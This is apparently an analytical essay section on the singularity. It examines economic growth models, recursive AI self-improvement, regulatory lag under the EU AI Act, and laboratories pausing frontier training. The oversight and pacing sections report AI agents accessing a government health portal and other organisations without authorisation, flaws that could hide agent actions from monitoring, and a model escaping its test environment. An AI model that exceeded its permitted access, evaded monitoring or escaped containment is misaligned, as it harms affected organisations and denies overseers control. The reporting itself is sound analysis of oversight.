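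Life expectancy at birth also overstates how much medicine has extended older people's lives, because it includes gains from preventing deaths in childhood. An American aged 65 could expect to live 17.2 more years in 1990 and 19.6 more in 2019, a gain of about one month per year. Longevity escape velocity requires a gain of twelve months per year.

Later research also suggests that life expectancy is rising more slowly. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas (2025) followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. From 1900 to 1938, each year's babies could expect to live about five and a half months longer than the previous year's. For people born from 1939 to 2000, they forecast gains of only two and a half to three and a half months per birth year. Much of the earlier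 improvement came from preventing deaths in early childhood, which are now so rare in these countries that preventing more would add little to life expectancy.

Escape velocity may still be possible. Olshansky's team makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing, and Kurzweil expects AI to find them. But he can't claim that existing trends lead to escape velocity, because the gains are shrinking. His date of the early 2030s also leaves little time for trials, since even a treatment discovered tomorrow would need years of testing to show that it lengthened lives.

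### What if only computing speeds up?

Slow progress elsewhere might not matter if computing took over enough of the economy. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2005) reduces this question to the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more computing people buy when its price falls. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much computing and spend the same amount. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more, and with 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less.

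If the elasticity stays below 1, computers do much the same jobs as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth fades away. If it stays above 1, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and each activity it takes over starts to improve as fast as chips do. This happened in communications around 1990, when technical progress jumped from 4% or 5% a year to 70% for anything that could be sent digitally. Growth continues at its usual rate of about 3% only if the elasticity is very close to 1, so Quiggin calls the situation a knife-edge.

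He thought it might stay there because many problems could be like weather forecasting, where steady improvement requires exponentially more computing power. In 2005 he guessed that the elasticity was slightly above 1. He doubted the singularity but wouldn't rule out a period of extremely fast growth.

The economist J. W. Mason, commenting on the 2012 reposting, thought the evidence had since ruled it out. Between 2001 and 2011, the value of all the computers in the United States rose 3%, while the value of all business equipment and software rose 39%. Official statistics still counted 133% more computing because the machines were better. Mason warned that such adjustments can automatically produce an elasticity of 1. If statisticians count one new computer as two old ones, and people spend what they spent before, the price will appear to have halved and the quantity to have doubled.

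The AI boom has reversed the trend Mason described. Sales of AI computing rose 40-fold between early 2023 and late 2025 while its price fell by a factor of two and a half, which implies an elasticity of about 4. Mason's other objections still apply, since demand for any new product starts from almost nothing, and companies buy chips partly because they expect profits later. But Quiggin's second case, in which computing spreads through the economy, looks much more plausible than it did in 2012.

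### Nordhaus's tests

Chip sales show how much companies are investing. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looks for effects on the whole economy. He defines the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. Production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. If computers and software, which he calls information capital, can easily replace those other inputs, faster computing will keep raising economic growth. If they can't, the scarce inputs will limit growth.

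In the first case, capital eventually produces nearly all output, which becomes proportional to A·K, where K is the amount of information capital and A is its productivity. If people invest a fixed share s of output, K grows at a rate proportional to s·A. Since A rises exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the economy grows as a double exponential, as computing does in Kurzweil's model. Nordhaus ran an example in which information capital improves by 10% a year and replaces labour fairly easily. Growth accelerated sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rose rapidly, even though workers' share of income shrank toward zero.

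He then checked American data for six signs that this process had begun.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of a singularity | Result | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily capital replaces labour | Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative, with a peak in the 1950s | None |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising towards 100% | Weakly positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
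| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Negative | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Weakly positive | More than a century away |
| Productivity outside the computer industries, in case official figures miss gains | Rising | Negative | None |

The date of 2100 comes from extrapolating the rise in capital's share of income, which had been almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's example, growth passes 20% a year when that share reaches 80%. He also examined consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1% a year.

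The two positive results are weak evidence for a singularity, because housing and measurement problems may explain much of the rise in capital's share. Nordhaus's projected dates are also weak evidence against an early singularity, because he assumes that past trends will continue unchanged, while he is testing a theory that they will speed up. His data end in 2014 or 2015. If machines can replace most workers only when they reach the human level, they would have little effect on earlier statistics, and Nordhaus accepts that the ease of replacing labour can change over time.

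More recent figures show no take-off either. Kurzweil avoided numerical growth forecasts in his 2005 book, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* found one in the January 2001 version of his essay, which put growth above 3.5% a year. US growth averaged a little over 2% a year from 2002 to 2024, with no obvious upward trend. Slower population growth explains part of the shortfall, so output per hour worked is a fairer measure. It has grown by about 2% a year since 2019, compared with 1.5% in the twelve years before that and 2.8% between 1947 and 1973. At 2% a year, output per hour takes 35 years to double, whereas the economy would double in less than four years at Nordhaus's threshold.

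### Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Kurzweil expects each advance to make the next one easier. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. In their most famous example, from Kurzweil's favourite industry, doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. If density doubled every two years, each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the last.

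"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research has become less productive in farming and medicine as well as in computing. Across the US economy, the growth produced by each researcher halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. Moore's law held for decades because the chip industry kept hiring more researchers, as better tools didn't make up for the harder problems.

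In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet had made the stronger claim that science advances at a roughly constant pace even though the resources devoted to it grow exponentially. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet in his judgement physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He argued that the first people in a field make the easy and important discoveries, so later researchers work harder for smaller results.

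Chollet illustrated this with a simulation of a field containing 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with the same total effort available, and pick the best combination of discoveries still left. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline and concluded that exponentially growing effort would yield linear progress.

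His numbers don't support that conclusion. In an exponential decline, each figure is the same fraction of the one before, but 310 is 39% of 801, while 246 is 79% of 310. Two researchers achieved 1.39 times as much as one, and three achieved 1.69 times as much, which is close to the square roots of two and three. If impact grows with the square root of effort, and effort grows exponentially, then progress also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until the field runs short of discoveries. Chollet is right that later discoveries take more effort, but whether progress becomes linear depends on how quickly the required effort rises and how often new fields open up.

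Chollet applied the same reasoning to a machine that improves itself. In his model, each discovery speeds up the machine's search for the next, but the gains shrink, as in Walsh's example, unless someone keeps giving it exponentially more computing power. He acknowledged that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained to be made. He had no data for the model and told readers to take it as something they had "read on a random blog".

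### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A good reply to the argument from diminishing returns is that the researchers in Bloom's figures were all people, whereas a company could copy an AI researcher. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that if AI automates AI research, the resulting feedback could outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

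Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. More research effort leads to better algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. AI progress would then accelerate without any additional people or chips if

r × c × e > 1.

Here r is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, c measures how much better algorithms raise AI's capabilities, and e measures how much more capable AI adds to research. If their product stayed above 1 permanently, growth would be hyperbolic. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove a similar result in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* and add that limits on electricity or data transfer could prevent runaway growth.

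Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and estimate c at 6.5. So e has to be at least 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual gain per point is 9% or less. Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. AI gave researchers little measurable help then, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that it multiplied their output by four. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. Output would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

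The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. The same paper cites another estimate in which algorithms improve tenfold each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the staff's estimate. But a fourfold gain is probably too high, and research effort may now be growing much faster than the paper assumes, both of which would raise the threshold. In a July note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

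The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's other figures are also its own:

- By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.
- In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
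- On a standard exercise in making a small training program run faster, its best model achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold one.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it is a good reason to measure AI's effects as well as poll people about them. The exercise in speeding up code is stronger evidence because a computer can check the result, though it covers only one small part of research.

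Anthropic also reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. This suggests that AI progress has accelerated, but spending on chips rose enormously over the same years, so we can't tell how much of the acceleration came from AI's own work. Research may also be hard to automate fully. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that repeated effort and other friction will make progress look closer to linear in hindsight.

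Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay mostly inside computing. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to speed up first at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and that messier fields could remain slow. AI laboratories could then develop several generations of algorithms during one drug trial, and Nordhaus's measures of the wider economy might barely change.

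## Can people and institutions keep up with the change?

For the metaphorical reading to hold, at least one important technology must change faster than people and institutions can respond, but the whole economy doesn't have to speed up.

Toffler's ratio between change and the capacity to absorb it can be quantified by dividing the time an institution needs to respond by the time the technology takes to double on some measure. This gives a lag in doublings. If a law takes six years and the technology doubles every two, the lag is three doublings. On the metaphorical reading, this lag should be long by historical standards and getting longer.

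A long lag in responding to change shows how far ahead lawmakers have to look, though it doesn't prove that the response has failed. The length of the lag depends heavily on which quantity is doubling, since AI's abilities improve within months but its use in offices and hospitals takes years to spread.

### Eighty months for a law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for and contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add rules for those during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" uses, which include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review.

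Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment has delayed them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The EU published the amendment on 24 July, nine days before the deadline, which the law firm Garrigues called "the very last minute". Even the earlier new date is about 80 months after the proposal. By comparison, Anthropic released new models seven weeks apart, on 22 September and 9 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

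According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The EU failed to keep up in that it passed a law before finishing the instructions, but it isn't clear that the speed of AI caused this. Standards committees are slow in most industries, and the Commission also wanted to lighten the burden on business. The amendment itself took only eight months from proposal to entry into force, so the EU can legislate quickly, at least to postpone requirements.

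The rest of the Act was not delayed. Bans on certain practices already applied, the amendment added new bans, and national authorities received their enforcement powers in August 2026.

Rules can also go out of date after they take effect. A commentator in Lawfare complains that many American bills treat AI as a static technology, with definitions that may not cover future models. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission change a key threshold without a new law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a level that the largest training runs of 2025 exceeded more than tenfold.

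### Oversight inside the laboratories

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government received no report of it for months. This delay is better evidence for the metaphor than the AI Act, because someone only had to notice what had happened and tell the people affected, not negotiate a law.

OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face breach in July, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that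 affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified the fixes.

Many people at AI laboratories now say they need more time. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary. Altman said that society may need time "to harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

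Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face breach showed what a swarm of more capable misaligned agents might do. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

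These admissions are harder to dismiss as salesmanship than claims that the singularity has arrived, because a company that says it can't fully oversee its own agents gives customers a reason to leave.

### Slow adoption

The best argument on the other side comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint 2025 essay, Narayanan distinguishes four stages, which are inventing a method, building products with it, early adoption, and the longer process of adaptation. A large language model is a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. He stresses the "big gap between models and products". Only the methods improve at the speed of model releases, and people mostly have to adjust to the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore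 expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, and according to Aalborg University's summary of their essay, existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

American factories took decades to adopt electric power. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first power stations. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. At first, factory owners put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept its shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

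American business figures fit this account. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that rate, it would double in a little over two years. Anthropic says the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, which would mean two doublings in those eight months. The survey doesn't measure how deeply firms depend on AI, so a bakery that drafts its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a software company that has handed over most of its programming.

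The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. In an earlier Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and ruled out average effects of more than 1% on earnings or hours through 2024, when AI programs were much weaker.

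Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, long a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, now thinks it likely that 10% of jobs will be displaced within a decade. That averages about 1% a year, and American employers already lay off roughly 1% of their workers every month. A labour market could absorb these losses if they were spread across occupations and ages, but the Stanford figures suggest that they may be concentrated among people starting their careers.

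Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An American degree also takes four years, so a student who sensibly chose computer science in 2022 graduated into a different market, and no university could have redesigned the course in time. The student may still find good work, since slower hiring in some jobs doesn't make the degree worthless.

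Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this but dispute its implications. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually but argues that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. The objection is correct, because slow early growth can't show how large the eventual change will be. A legal scholar reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in Jotwell adds that its argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

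The incidents of 2026 raise a more serious problem. Slow adoption protects people only from effects that depend on adoption, and the agent that got into the Medicare portal could do so without any Australian official adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about offices and hospitals, where someone has to buy the product, test it and change how people work. Their account is much less reassuring about a laboratory's own agents, or about criminals, who can use a new model on the day they get it.

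### Was industrial Britain any better at keeping up?

Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802, to protect apprentices in the cotton mills. Local volunteers were supposed to enforce it and mostly didn't. Parliament didn't create paid factory inspectors until 1833, and there were four for about 3,000 textile mills. Edward Baines, who wrote a history of the cotton industry in 1835, estimated that the number of power looms in Britain rose from 2,400 in 1813 to 100,000 in 1833, which is a doubling every 3.7 years.

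The table compares this delay with the 80 months between the proposal of the AI Act and the first date for its high-risk duties. It uses a constant doubling rate for each technology throughout, although the rates come from shorter periods.

| Response | What doubled | Doubling time | Lag in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory law, 1802 to 1833 | Power looms in use | 3.7 years | 8 |
| EU AI Act, 2021 to 2027 | Length of software tasks AI can complete | 4 to 7 months | 11 to 20 |
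| EU AI Act, 2021 to 2027 | AI computing power sold per quarter | 6 months | 13 |
| EU AI Act, 2021 to 2027 | Share of US firms using AI | 2.3 years | 3 |

Computing power is the closest match to looms, since both measure machinery. Looms multiplied about 40-fold in twenty years, and sales of AI computing power grew as much in under three. AI computing power doubled about seven times as fast as looms did, but the EU's law also arrived nearly five times as fast as Parliament's. Measured in doublings, the lag is longer than it was in 1833, but by much less than the speed of AI alone would suggest. If AI's growth is measured by the share of firms using it, the EU kept up much better than the British Parliament did.

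People usually fall behind, and they can stay behind for a long time. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later in the century. Britain had about 240,000 hand-loom weavers in 1820 and only about 43,000 by 1850. The country adapted to the power loom, but many of the weavers never did. The claim that society has always coped is incomplete without an account of which people coped and how long it took them.

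Britain's experience also counts against the strongest form of the metaphor, because Parliament could still regulate the factories after a lag of eight doublings. In 1847 it limited women and young people to ten hours of work a day. Although there were few inspectors, they gave Parliament evidence it had lacked before.

### Is the pace a force or a choice?

Companies help set the pace of AI development, although "keeping up" suggests that society only follows technology. Buyers' spending accounted for three quarters of the growth in AI computing from 2023 to 2025, and companies can decide to spend less or to wait. Several did so in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September when a research model gained limited access to the internet. According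 to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is aimed at AI's contribution to AI research, which METR found in November was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

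These pauses are short by the laboratories' own measure of progress. Task length doubles every four months, so 11 days is about a tenth of the doubling time and six weeks is about a third. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for would cover three to six doublings.

As *Same Song, New Ticker* complains, outsiders also can't check Anthropic's delay, because nobody else saw the original schedule and the company kept releasing products. The critic concedes that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had disclosed one to investors and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic has since let METR assess its models and safety practices, which could make later pauses easier to verify.

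Companies don't slow down more because each one's pace depends on its rivals. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by continuing regardless of what the others do. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Governments face the same problem. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese development.

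So the pace is a result of choices, but no single company or government can choose it for everyone. The metaphorical reading is half right, because someone at one laboratory, or a minister in a small country, does face a speed that others have set. Companies and governments could still slow down together, and nothing in the technology prevents it. The belief in a law of progress, which worried Horner, makes slowing down together harder.

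The amount of restraint needed depends on how long it takes to learn to control much more capable systems. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making them that small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to help secure one. Neither man can show how long the research will take, but Lifland's position has the advantage of not depending on finishing it in a year or two.

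OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, co-written by Altman and published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, says that we must make "deliberate choices" about the world we want to build. It proposes a different rule, under which laboratories could pass capability thresholds only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. A fixed waiting period gives people more time, whereas a threshold would delay the technology until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. The proposal would work only if rival laboratories accepted the same thresholds and someone independent judged the safeguards.

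### What would count against the metaphor?

The claim that change outruns the response would be in trouble if the lag grew shorter while AI kept improving. Several findings over the next few years would point that way:

- The EU's high-risk duties apply in December 2027 without another postponement, and authorities enforce them successfully against systems that nobody had imagined in 2021.
- Governments learn within days, rather than months, that an AI agent has entered their systems.
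- The employment gap for young workers narrows while more firms adopt AI.
- A laboratory holds back a model at an agreed threshold, and outside evaluators confirm it.

The employment finding would need the most care, because a general hiring boom could narrow the gap without any change in training or education. The others test specific institutions, some of which have already moved quickly. The United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents about two months after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September and had an agreement with METR in October. Both steps took much less time than the AI Act. But a hotline is useful only if companies detect the incidents, and in the Medicare case the report took months.

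A second postponement of the high-risk duties would support the metaphor, especially if the standards were ready but new kinds of AI had made them useless. If the standards were just late again, the committee would be at fault. A stall in AI progress would shorten the lag, but it wouldn't show that people or institutions had become better at responding.
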